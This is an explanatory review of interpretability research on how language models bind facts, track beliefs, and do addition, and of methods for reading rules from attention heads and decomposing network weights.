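The bell curve is wider for positions in the middle of the list, and u and t depend on which group they refer to. For a list of 20 groups, this makes 44 adjustable numbers. The formula used these numbers to predict how the model gemma-2-2b-it would divide its probability among the groups for 8,000 combinations of the three signals, some of which were held back for testing. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, it scored 0.95. A formula with only an exact position scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 for treating all groups as equally likely. A formula with the other two signals but not position scored 0.67.

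The same mixture appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights, although only two were tested on all ten tasks. Adding irrelevant sentences between the groups changed the mixture. By 10,000 added tokens, the lexical signal had weakened, and positional information had almost disappeared for most groups in the first half of the list. A rule fitted to short texts would therefore overestimate how reliably the model retrieves facts from long ones.

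### Beliefs and changing facts

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. The model has to say what one character believes a container holds. The main experiments used Llama-3-70B-Instruct and 80 stories that it had answered correctly, so the results explain its successes better than its mistakes.

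In Prakash and colleagues' account, the model numbers the characters, containers and drinks in order of appearance, and gathers the numbers for each set of three at the token for the drink. To answer the question, it first uses the numbers for the character and container to look up the number of the drink, then uses that number to look up the drink. They call each of these steps a lookback. It works much like following a pointer in a computer program, where a pointer stores the location of some data instead of the data.

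One experiment separates the pointer from the data especially well. In the original story, the first drink is beer and the second is coffee, and the right answer is coffee. In another story, the right answer is tea, the first drink. Prakash and colleagues copied the last token's activation from the tea story into the original. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, because the activation already contained the drink. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model consistently answered "beer", which is the right answer to neither story. At that stage the activation encoded "the first drink", which in the original story is beer.

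So far the model is only retrieving information, and it might do the same for a question that doesn't mention beliefs. Beliefs matter more when the story adds that one character can see what the other does. Prakash and colleagues found evidence of a third lookback, which connects the sentence about who can see whom with the later question. Replacing that sentence's activations in layers 10 to 23 could change the answer from "unknown" to the correct drink. This lookback may retrieve the number of the character who is seen, but stories with only two characters aren't enough to tell.

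Facts can also change partway through a text. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) used texts in which Box R contains a rabbit and Box S contains a sock, followed by an instruction to swap them. A model could update its record of both boxes immediately, or keep the old record and apply the swap only when a question requires it.

The evidence favours the second possibility. Information about the sock went directly from its original mention to the answer, without passing through an updated record of Box R. Information about the boxes went through the swap sentence. In Gemma2-9B, Oh and Demberg traced this behaviour to 38 of the model's 672 attention heads, the units within attention layers that each move information separately. With only those heads working normally, accuracy was 0.89, compared with 1.00 for the full model and 0.34 for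 random sets of 38 heads. In one group of heads, changing where they attended was enough to raise the model's score for the rabbit, as if the swap hadn't happened.

Oh and Demberg found such circuits in four models, but the tags were in different parts of the attention heads in the Gemma family than in the Llama family. The general strategy may carry over between models even when a detailed description of the circuit does not.

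A search for features could miss this relation. Before the question, there may be no activation that records that the sock is in Box R. Someone who inspected the model just after the swap could find the old pairing and wrongly conclude that the model had failed to process the change.

### Mechanisms that remain on paper

Tags have the best support in language models, though most of it comes from short texts built from templates. The evidence for echo features is only suggestive. Bricken and colleagues' dictionary had one latent for prepositions in scientific text and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry, but no single latent for English prepositions. These could be echoes or ordinary splitting. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest looking for one matrix that maps many latents onto their duplicates. Finding one would be strong evidence for echoes, but none of the experiments on tags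 or tensor products included this test.

The matrix representation of trees is also hypothetical. Language models do represent some grammatical trees, but the known example works differently. In BERT, a language model from 2018, a fixed linear map turns each word's activations into a point, and the squared distance between two points approximates the number of steps between their words in the sentence's grammatical tree. The tree is therefore spread over many tokens and can be read without M₁ or M₂.

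Evidence for binding is weakest in models that have to fit a whole scene into one vector, where tags on separate tokens can't help. CLIP, which matches images with captions, is one such model. Wattenberg and Viégas cite a 2022 study that looked for tensor products and related kinds of binding in CLIP, with largely negative results.

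## Can the rules be read from a network's weights?

So far, researchers can read only some of the rules from a network's weights. They can read some directly from the weights of attention heads, and they have split a small language model's weights into about 10,000 parts, many with recognisable functions. But a list of 10,000 parts is much like a catalog of features.

### Patterns the network doesn't use

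Activations are processed inputs, so they contain patterns from the data whether or not the network uses them. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (Chughtai and Bushnaq, 2025) therefore distinguishes features of the activations, which describe the statistics of a layer's activations, from features of the model, which make the network's own computation look simplest. The paper argues that any method that studies one layer's activations in isolation, such as a sparse autoencoder (SAE), will tend to find features of the activations.

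One of their examples is a network that computes something from two numbers, x and y. The point (x, y) lies on a complicated curve in all of the network's data, but the network treats x and y as unrelated. Someone who studies the activations will find the curve and may think the network represents it.

Conversely, what the network does use may not stand out. The two neurons that compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) have activations (x, 0) when x is positive and (0, −x) when it is negative, so an SAE would probably learn a "positive" latent and a "negative" latent. Both labels would be accurate, but if the next layer uses only the sum, the sign of x has no effect on the rest of the network. Chughtai and Bushnaq make the same point with ten neurons that approximate x², where only one direction in a ten-dimensional space affects later computation.

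They also apply this to coloured shapes. An SAE can learn pairs like "red circle" even when the network stores colour and shape separately. If an SAE did learn separate latents for colour and shape, later layers might still read the pairs. One layer's activations therefore can't establish whether the network uses the pairs or the separate features, because that depends on what later layers compute.

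In the replies to *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, one reader objected that researchers can test a feature by changing it and seeing whether the output changes. This exposes features that have no effect, but a direction that is only close to the right one would also pass the test. Another reader thought it valuable to know that a network represents red squares, even if the network breaks them down differently. Chughtai and Bushnaq replied that one could defend the raw neurons in the same way. A third reader pointed out that weights don't reveal what a network is about, because the same weights could sort A from B harmlessly in one setting and dangerously in another. Chughtai and Bushnaq agreed that their argument is not conclusive. It shows that researchers need to know how a network uses its activations, and the weights are one place to find out.

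### Rules in an attention head

To move information to the current token, an attention head gives each earlier token a score, turns the scores into shares of attention that add up to 1, and adds up what it reads from the tokens in those proportions. In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) rewrite this calculation in terms of SAE latents. The score multiplies the current token's activation by the earlier token's, so if each activation is a sum of latents, the score is a sum over pairs of latents:

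score = sum of fⱼ(current) × fₖ(earlier) × A(j, k)

The f's are the strengths of the latents, and A(j, k) is a fixed number that depends only on the head's weights and the two latents' directions. A second fixed number, V(k), measures how much the head's attending to latent k raises or lowers a particular output latent.

Suppose the output latent stands for "English". If A is high for "speaks" and "Canadian city", and V is positive for "Canadian city", we can read off the rule

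[Canadian city] … speaks → English

Friedman and colleagues call this a skip-gram rule, because any number of words can come in between. The rule should fail for Montreal, a Canadian city. If A is also high for "speaks" and "Montreal" but V is negative for "Montreal", the result is an absence rule, which suppresses "English" when "Montreal" appears.

To see how the two interact, suppose a text contains Vancouver, with a score of 2, and four irrelevant tokens, each with a score of 0. Attention is proportional to e raised to the score, so Vancouver gets 7.4/(7.4 + 4) = 65% of it. If V is 1 for Vancouver and 0 for the rest, the "English" output latent has a value of 0.65. Adding Montreal, with a score of 3 and a V of −1, changes the sum to (7.4 − 20.1)/31.5 = −0.40. The ReLU then sets the latent to zero, even though Vancouver is still in the text.

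When the competing tokens have equal scores and opposite V's, the head follows a counting rule, and its output depends on which token is more common. A head can also count a single word by comparing it with the first token of the text. If the word and the first token have the same score and all other tokens get negligible attention, n occurrences of the word get n/(n + 1) of the attention, which is 0.5 for one occurrence, 0.67 for two and 0.75 for three. Subtracting 0.6 before the ReLU gives a latent that is active only when the word occurs at least twice. Friedman and colleagues found a latent in the first layer of GPT-2 small that tends to be more active when "games" appears several times.

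Absence rules are easy to miss in an ordinary catalog because they matter in texts where the latent does not activate, while the catalog's labels come from the texts that activate it most.

To test the rules, Friedman and colleagues trained an SAE with 2,048 latents on each head of GPT-2 small. The dictionary for the heads' inputs had 24,576 latents, giving 604 million possible pairs. For each output latent, they narrowed these to 10,000 candidates, ranked them, and predicted that the latent would be active whenever a text contained one of the top pairs. About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most latents well. Latents in later layers needed more rules, and the rules still fitted less well. The test was fairly easy because it compared the texts that activate a latent most strongly with random texts that don't activate it, and few random texts closely resemble the ones that do.

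The paper gives inconsistent figures for absence rules. In the first layer, they affect over a fourth of the latents according to the abstract and over a third according to the introduction. The results section reports them for the majority of latents, and they become more common in later layers. All these figures come from a lenient check, which only requires an input latent that has a negative V and would attract more attention than the main one. In real text, only 5% to 25% of the examples that matched a skip-gram rule also contained the distracting latent. Those examples had lower activations on average, and in the first layer, inserting distracting words lowered the activation further. So absence rules affect the model, but it is unclear how often.

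One latent is active at the end of web addresses, after "://" and "com", unless the text contains "twitter". V is 0.119 for "://" and −0.007 for "twitter", so "twitter" suppresses the latent almost entirely by drawing attention away from "://".

These count as rules in this reference's sense because someone could apply them to a text that nobody has run through the model. But GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so at 100 rules per latent there would be about 29 million rules. The head's own arithmetic is a shorter description, because two matrices of 49,152 numbers each, together with the dictionary, determine all 604 million values of A. The rules are also written in terms of SAE latents, so any faults in the latents carry over to the rules.

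### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition tries to do without a dictionary of activations. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts, called parameter components. The usual part reads the activation along one direction v and writes the result along another direction u:

output of one part = u × (v · x)

The matrix can be split into more parts than it has rows or columns, which allows for computations in superposition. The method has three basic requirements: the parts must add up to the original weights, only a few should be needed for each input, and each should be simple.

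Many different splits meet the first demand. For example, a matrix that passes on two numbers unchanged is the sum of a part that copies the first number and a part that copies the second. It is also the sum of a part that writes the average of the two numbers in both places and a part that writes half their difference, with opposite signs. If each input has only one nonzero number, the copying parts are better, because each input needs only one of them. If the two numbers in each input are either equal or opposite, the averaging and difference parts are better for the same reason. The weights are the same in both cases, so researchers need data to choose between the splits. They therefore still depend on the choice of inputs when they split up weights instead of activations.

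The method has gone through three versions since early 2025. The first, attribution-based parameter decomposition, used gradients to estimate how much each part contributed to an output. Each part could be as large as the whole network, so the method required too much computation for anything but small examples. Stochastic parameter decomposition, also from 2025, used parts that each read and write one direction in a single matrix. It trained a second network to predict which parts are needed for an input, and checked the predictions by removing random amounts of the other parts. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) introduced adversarial parameter decomposition, which replaces many of the random removals with the most damaging ones it can find. It also adds a penalty on parts that are needed for many inputs, because a single part can otherwise combine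 two unrelated jobs.

### Removing parts in the worst combination

The three demands are not enough to rule out a lookup table. For example, suppose a very small network multiplies its input by 3, and its data are the whole numbers from 1 to 100. The correct decomposition has one part with weight 3. Another decomposition that meets the demands has a separate part with weight 3 for each of the 100 inputs, plus a leftover part with weight −297. The parts add up to 300 − 297 = 3, each input needs only its own part to get the right answer, and each part is as simple as possible. But this decomposition is a lookup table, with no part for an input of 101.

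Bushnaq and colleagues describe lookup tables of this kind and exclude them with a fourth demand. If the method marks some parts as unneeded for an input, removing any combination of them, fully or partly, should leave the output almost unchanged. The lookup table fails this test. For the input 7, removing every unneeded part except the one for 8 makes the total weight 6 and doubles the output.

Nobody can test every combination, and random ones may miss the damaging cases. Suppose the method marks 100 parts as unneeded for some input, but half of them each raise a token's score by 0.1 and the other half each lower it by 0.1, so their effects cancel. Multiplying each part by a random number between 0 and 1 typically shifts the score by about 0.3. Removing only the 50 parts that lower the score raises it by 5. Adversarial parameter decomposition searches for such combinations during training.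 It repeatedly adjusts how much of each part to remove, moving in whichever direction damages the output most.

The same example shows how an adversary can be too strict. The 100 small effects might only be interference between features, and an explanation that included them all would be long and not very informative. Bushnaq and colleagues have no firm answer to how much robustness is enough, but they suggest that a decomposition should withstand the removals people are likely to try in practice.

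### A language model in 10,000 parts

Bushnaq and colleagues split 24 matrices of a four-layer language model into parts. These matrices contain about 28 million of the model's 67 million weights. They allowed for 38,912 parts, but the method used only 9,972. On average, a token needs 205 of these, or about 2%.

The parts reproduce the model fairly well, though how well depends on which ones are kept. The last column of the table shows how far into training the original model was when it had the same loss.

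| Parts left in | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without the small leftover | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed parts, and random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only the parts with some estimated importance | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only the parts with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

A loss of 3.02 means the correct token typically gets about three quarters of the probability it had in the original model. A model trained with much less compute than the original could reach the same loss.

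The adversary did much more damage. Bushnaq and colleagues measured it by KL divergence, which is zero when two models make identical predictions and grows as their predictions differ. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for damaging removals, 3.8 after 80 steps, and 40 after 320. Removing some combinations of supposedly unneeded parts therefore ruins the model's predictions.

They also traced some circuits. Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. One path through the parts uses attention in the last layer to carry information about femaleness from "princess" to "lost". Removing one part on this path changes the top prediction to "his". A second path responds to the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun such as "her" more likely.

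Six parts are enough to produce this prediction. With only those six, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895, and the network also predicts "her" after "The lady lost". But when the adversary chose how much of the other parts to leave in, the probability fell below 0.0005. With the adversary running, Bushnaq and colleagues selected a circuit of 150 parts that keeps the probability at 0.443. Many of the extra parts presumably lower the probability of other words. Most published circuits come from methods without an adversary, so some of them may also be too small.

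The corresponding sentence about a prince gave a circuit of 160 parts, and 95 of them also appear at the same positions in the princess circuit. The six-part version of the prince circuit predicts "his" even when the sentence is about a princess. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that the model has a male default, which signs of femaleness override. If so, this is a small rule with an exception, much like the rule about Canadian cities.

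### Rewiring a model, and trying larger ones

If the parts are real mechanisms, people should be able to rewire them. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, tried this with a version of the method that needs less compute because it splits up only the weights that matter for chosen inputs and leaves the rest in one block. They applied it to a 12-layer model and two common lines of Python, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". In each of two pairs of parts, they swapped the directions that the two parts write to. The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", and its predictions on other text barely changed.

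The method does not train for this kind of swap, so the swap's success is good evidence that the descriptions of what the parts do are correct. These are short memorised phrases, though, and Vigouroux and Sharkey expect knowledge about the world to be harder to edit.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) proposes a different method, activation-supported parameter decomposition, which has produced results for larger models. It learns an SAE and a set of weight parts together, and pairs each part with an SAE latent so that the part is on exactly when the latent is active. Training compares the parts' combined output with the original matrix's output, so the method doesn't need to trace effects through later layers.

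Cao and colleagues applied this to one matrix in each of three models, including an attention matrix in Qwen-3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. They split that matrix into 36,864 parts, of which an average of 32 were active on each token. To measure how understandable the parts were, they gave an AI judge four texts that activate a part and one that activates a different part, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would score 0.20.

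| Model | Activation-supported | Transcoder | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.22 |

A transcoder is a relative of the SAE that learns to reproduce a layer's output from its input. Cao and colleagues adapted one for parameter decomposition, and on Qwen-3-8B the adapted transcoder did about as well as their own method. The adversarial method performed at or near chance on the two larger models. Cao and colleagues were comparing a rival method with their own, and only on single matrices, but their results suggest that adversarial decomposition won't scale up without changes.

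The parts also allowed more precise editing. In Qwen-3-8B, removing the parts that most affect a chosen output latent was 6.7 times as selective as removing random parts, compared with 0.9 times for adversarial decomposition. Even with the more selective parts, the change in the chosen latent was only about 5% as large as the change in the other latents.

The new method doesn't require the parts to add up to the weights or to survive removal in any combination. When Cao and colleagues added these requirements to their methods, the results were mixed or worse. But these requirements were what ruled out lookup tables. A part that switches on with an SAE latent may also have the same faults as that latent, including those that led people to study weights.

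### A list of computations

Some of the evidence suggests that the parts work like rules. In the second layer of the 67-million-weight model, attention scores depend on 15 parts that read the current token and 48 that read earlier tokens, which gives 720 possible interactions. One part that reads the current token responds to verbs like "is" and "seems", and one that reads earlier tokens responds to "it". Together they make one attention head, and to a small extent a second, attend from the verb back to "it", which helps the model recognise phrases like "it is unusual". This also happens when the "it" belongs to an unrelated earlier sentence. Someone who knew the two parts could have predicted this mistake, but a list of phrases the model handles correctly would not have revealed it.

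The number of parts also seems to depend more on the network than on the researcher. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with room for between half and four times as many parts, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (counted slightly differently from the figure above). Transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all the room they had by splitting latents into narrower ones.

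It is less certain that the method finds the same parts each time. Vigouroux and Sharkey report that when two decompositions of this model started from different random numbers, the best-matching parts had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5. That is much closer than unrelated directions would be, but not close enough to treat the parts as a definitive list. Decompositions for just the two lines of Python agreed more closely.

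The full list may not be shorter than the weights either. Each part takes 1,536 numbers in an attention matrix and 3,840 in an MLP matrix, so 9,972 parts take between 15 and 38 million numbers, while the matrices themselves have 28 million. The account of a single token is shorter, since its 205 parts take at most 0.8 million numbers. For GPT-2 small, Cao and colleagues used 442,368 parts, 12 times the number of its MLP neurons.

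Some parts are also very specific. Vigouroux and Sharkey searched for every part the small model uses to process CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages, and found 1,638. One responds to indentation in CSS but not in Python, whereas a general rule for indentation would cover both. The targeted method may make parts look narrower than they are, because it only has to explain CSS.

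The earlier example of coloured shapes shows why the method can favour a list even when the network follows a simple rule. Nine neurons each add one colour to one shape, subtract 1 and apply a ReLU. We could split the weights into six parts, one for each colour and one for each shape, where the "red" part writes to all three red neurons. A red circle then needs two parts, "red" and "circle". We could also split the weights into nine parts, one for each neuron, so that a red circle needs only one. The other eight can be removed in any combination, because their neurons never get above zero. Both versions add up to the weights and survive the adversary, but the nine-part version needs fewer parts per input, and each part is needed less often. The nine-part list therefore does better on the training objective than the six-part version.

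Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that a short description of the weights an input uses is only a stand-in for a short description of the computation. Their method for grouping parts into larger components combines parts that are needed for the same tokens. Processing a picture of one coloured shape never requires more than one of the nine parts, so the method would not group them, and someone would still have to notice that all nine do the same thing.

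## Does a network follow one general rule or many special cases?

Networks can do either. Researchers have found a general rule in small networks trained on a single kind of sum, but language models seem to do arithmetic by combining many partial rules. Sums make a good test because researchers already know the correct rule and only have to check whether the network follows it.

### Adding on a circle

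Addition modulo 113 is ordinary addition, except that one subtracts 113 from any total of 113 or more, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The numbers from 0 to 112 form 113 × 113 = 12,769 ordered pairs, and a network could store the answer to each. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with about 226,000 weights on 30% of the pairs. The network soon got all of these right but failed on the rest, as a lookup table of the training pairs would. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get nearly all the other pairs right. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

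The trained network arranges the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock face. Number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. The network represents this angle by its cosine and sine. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, using the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

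The network scores each possible answer c by

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

For the right answer, this is cos 0 = 1, the highest possible value. Totals above 112 need no special treatment, because 113 steps always make a whole number of turns.

Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, which is 2. With k = 1, neighbouring numbers are about 51 degrees apart, and the scores are:

| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
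|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Score with k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores 0.38 higher than the best wrong answer, and with two the lead grows to 1.60, because wrong answers that score nearly as high on one circle score low on the other. With 113 numbers, a single circle would give a lead of less than 0.002. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

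Nanda and colleagues checked this account by removing parts of the computation. The output weights use ten directions in the MLP layer's activations, a cosine and a sine for each of five frequencies. Along one of these directions, the activations were close to 44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb), and the identity for cos(w(a + b)) requires the two numbers to be equal. Removing all ten directions raised the loss from almost zero to 5.27, which is worse than random guessing (ln 113 = 4.73). Keeping only these ten halved the original loss. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made performance much worse, while removing every frequency except those five cut the loss by 70%, so the parts of the output that the rule leaves out were slightly harming performance.

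This is close to the best evidence there is for a generative account. Five whole numbers and some school-level trigonometric identities replace a table of 12,769 entries, and they also explain the network's answers for pairs that were not in its training data. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same identities in a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise, when the numbers were given as images.

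### Two algorithms with the same answers

Knowing the rule that a network's answers obey doesn't tell us how the network computes them. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks on addition modulo 59 and found two different algorithms, both with perfect accuracy. They call the algorithm described above the Clock.

The other, the Pizza, starts by averaging the two numbers' points on the circle. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2 o'clock, and so does the midpoint between 12 and 4. The midpoint between 10 and 6 lies in the direction of 8 o'clock, on the same line through the centre. All three pairs add up to 4 on a clock, so the line identifies the answer. The midpoint is nearer the centre when the two numbers are further apart, which gives the score an extra factor:

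|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

For opposite numbers such as 1 and 7, the midpoint is the centre, and every answer scores zero. The networks make up for this by using several circles, since numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle usually aren't on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a Pizza network with only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and to zero for certain differences between the two numbers. With three circles, it was 91.4%. The accuracy of a Clock network didn't depend on the difference, and three circles were enough for 100%. Two networks that give the same answer to every input can therefore lose accuracy differently when circles are removed from both.

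The architecture largely determined which algorithm appeared. The Clock has to multiply cosines and sines, which attention makes possible. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons can compute easily. As Zhong and colleagues increased the influence of attention, networks switched sharply from Pizza to Clock. Wider networks switched only when attention had more influence.

Many networks used neither algorithm in a clean form. Only 34% of the one-layer networks with perfect accuracy passed a strict test for circular representations, and the share was 6% to 12% for networks with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how these networks add.

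*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that a single abstract algorithm covers the known variants. The details of each variant could still take very different amounts of space to describe. The paper cites earlier work in which one-layer networks without attention used every available frequency, which for addition modulo 113 would be 56 frequencies instead of five.

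### How language models add

Even ordinary addition can lead a network to learn several algorithms instead of one general rule. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, studied a one-layer transformer trained only to add multi-digit numbers. It handled the digits in parallel, used different algorithms for different positions, and had a high loss on one rare kind of sum.

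In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the neurons that matter most when language models trained on general text answer questions like "226 − 68 =". They studied four models with 6 to 70 billion weights. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough for most of the model's performance on each operation. Of these 3,200 neurons, 91% matched a simple pattern. One neuron, for example, is most active when the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. Others respond to a property of one operand, such as being even. Many small increases can add up to give 158 the highest score without any one neuron identifying the exact answer.

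Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics. To test it, they switched off all the neurons that matched one pattern. Accuracy on sums that fit the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, and it fell less on other sums. Each heuristic therefore matters mostly for the sums that fit its pattern, and the remaining heuristics can often make up for its loss. Switching off neurons for several of a sum's patterns at once reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons with unrelated patterns.

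The researchers also looked at the sums the model got wrong. These didn't have fewer matching neurons than the sums it got right, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer. One weakness of the study is that the researchers chose the patterns themselves and counted a neuron as a match even when the overlap was only 60%.

In a March 2025 paper on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They used a transcoder whose latents can each write to several later layers, and found two main paths. In the first, which estimates the size of the answer, a latent for adding something near 36 to something near 60 leads to one for a sum near 92. In the second, which looks up the last digit, a latent for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to one for a sum ending in 5. A rough estimate is enough because any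 ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, and between 88 and 97 that number is 95.

The researchers then reversed some of the latents by setting them to the negative of their normal values. Reversing the latents for "ends in 6" disrupted the last-digit path but left the estimate mostly intact, and the model answered 98, as if the last digits were 9 and 9. Reversing the latents for "ends in 9" gave 91 instead of the 92 expected from 6 + 6, so the researchers warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. Reversing the latents for the rough estimates of the two inputs disrupted the estimate path but left the last digits alone, so the two paths are largely separate.

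The last-digit path amounts to a table of up to 100 entries. A table is useful because a latent computed directly from the two digits can't detect exactly the sums that make 5, for the same reason that a weighted sum couldn't pick out red circles and blue squares. If the latent is active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. A network can get around this by first detecting particular pairs of digits and then combining the pairs that give the same result.

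Entries in this table can still be general in another way, by applying in different contexts. A companion paper on the Transformer Circuits Thread found the "6 plus 9" latent active in astronomical tables, spreadsheets and citations. To predict the year of volume 36 of a journal whose first volume appeared in 1960, the model has to add 36 to 1959, which gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the latent with the one for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998. The model's own explanation of its arithmetic did not reveal this mechanism. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do in school.

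### Heuristics or a helix?

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found something closer to the Clock. In three language models, they approximated the activation for a number a using nine quantities: a itself, and the cosine and sine of a on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Together, the line and circles form a kind of helix. The circle with period 10 tracks the last digit, and the one with period 2 tracks whether the number is even.

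To test whether GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, uses the helix, researchers gave it a sum with the wrong first number and replaced that number's activation. Replacing it with the right number's real activation raised the score of the right answer by up to 8.34, and replacing it with the helix approximation raised the score by up to 7.21. An approximation using nine general-purpose directions, chosen to capture as much variation as possible, raised it by up to 6.13, and one using a polynomial with nine terms raised it by up to 3.09. The helix worked less well on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, where it did worse than the general-purpose directions.

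GPT-J also seems to construct a helix for the answer. MLP layers 14 to 18 build it from the helices for a and b, and later layers convert it into the output. But Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the calculation that combines the two helices, and they point out that Nanda and colleagues hadn't managed this in their small network either. So it is still a hypothesis that GPT-J uses the trigonometric identities.

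*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* (Goodfire, 2026) suggests that a network's mechanisms can be quite general. In layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, the same neurons help answer questions about numbers, days and months. To find the month six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. The model represents the sum on circles, and when researchers changed the sum there, the month in the model's answer changed too. However, they made the circles many times larger than they naturally are, so part of the explanation remains open.

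The accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. Nikankin and colleagues studied two of the same models as Kantamneni and Tegmark, and many of the patterns Nikankin's team found are easy to describe with circles. A neuron that responds to even numbers follows a wave with period 2, and one that responds to answers ending in 8 can combine waves with periods 10, 5 and 2. Kantamneni and Tegmark approximated 4,587 important neurons in GPT-J with lines and waves, and the approximations gave about 75% of the real neurons' performance. The Anthropic researchers see their two paths as high- and low-precision versions of the same method, but they also found latents that waves don't describe well, such as one for numbers starting with 95.

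Researchers still disagree about whether one algorithm connects the parts. Numbers can lie on a circle whether a later layer adds their angles or looks up pairs of digits. One test would be to move an input halfway between 6 and 7 on the last-digit circle while the network adds 9 to it. If the network adds angles, the result should land halfway between 5 and 6. A lookup table has no entry for this case, so it may not give a sensible result.

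### Predicting orbits without gravity

A network can also make excellent predictions without learning the law behind its data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. The transformer's predictions of planets' positions in new systems explained more than 99.99% of the variance.

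They then trained the network further to predict the strength of the gravitational force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where the m's are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them. To find out what law the network's predictions followed, they searched for a formula that fitted the predictions in each of five samples of solar systems. They got five different formulas, all nonsense. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. The same search recovered Newton's law in every sample when the predictions came from a model that had been given the true masses, positions and velocities.

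The comparison is somewhat unfair to the transformer. A planet's own mass affects the force but hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun, so the positions contain little information about that mass. But they do contain the distance, and the transformer got the effect of distance wrong too. Predicting orbits accurately doesn't require knowing the forces. Kepler described the orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them.

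Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on networks trained to predict moves in Othello. They gave every board position a random label, 0 or 1, and trained each network further on a small number of examples. A network that had organised its knowledge around the board should give the same label to any two games that lead to the same position. The transformer scored 0.703 on this, where 1 is perfect, and an untrained transformer scored 0.708. In another experiment, networks learned to output the board. They often produced a wrong board with the same legal moves as the true one, and their original training had required only legal moves.

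This need not contradict the success of Lee and colleagues in reading and changing the board inside an Othello network, because a network can compute the board and still not rely on it when learning something new. Further training may draw on whatever information is easiest to use, so the test is better evidence of what the network will learn next than of how it chooses its moves.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) looks to inductive biases, the kinds of solution a network tends to learn, to explain why the law of gravity failed to emerge. Vafa and colleagues mention a 2023 network that did recover Newton's law of gravity from orbits. Its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into its architecture.

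### When to expect a rule, and how short it can be

The training setup for modular addition encouraged the network to learn a rule. The network had only one task, and training included weight decay, which continually shrinks all the weights. Nanda and colleagues found that the circuit for the rule needed smaller weights than the memorised answers, so weight decay favoured it. Without weight decay or something similar, their networks only memorised the answers. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) also treats the trained network as a combination of a generalising circuit and a memorising one.

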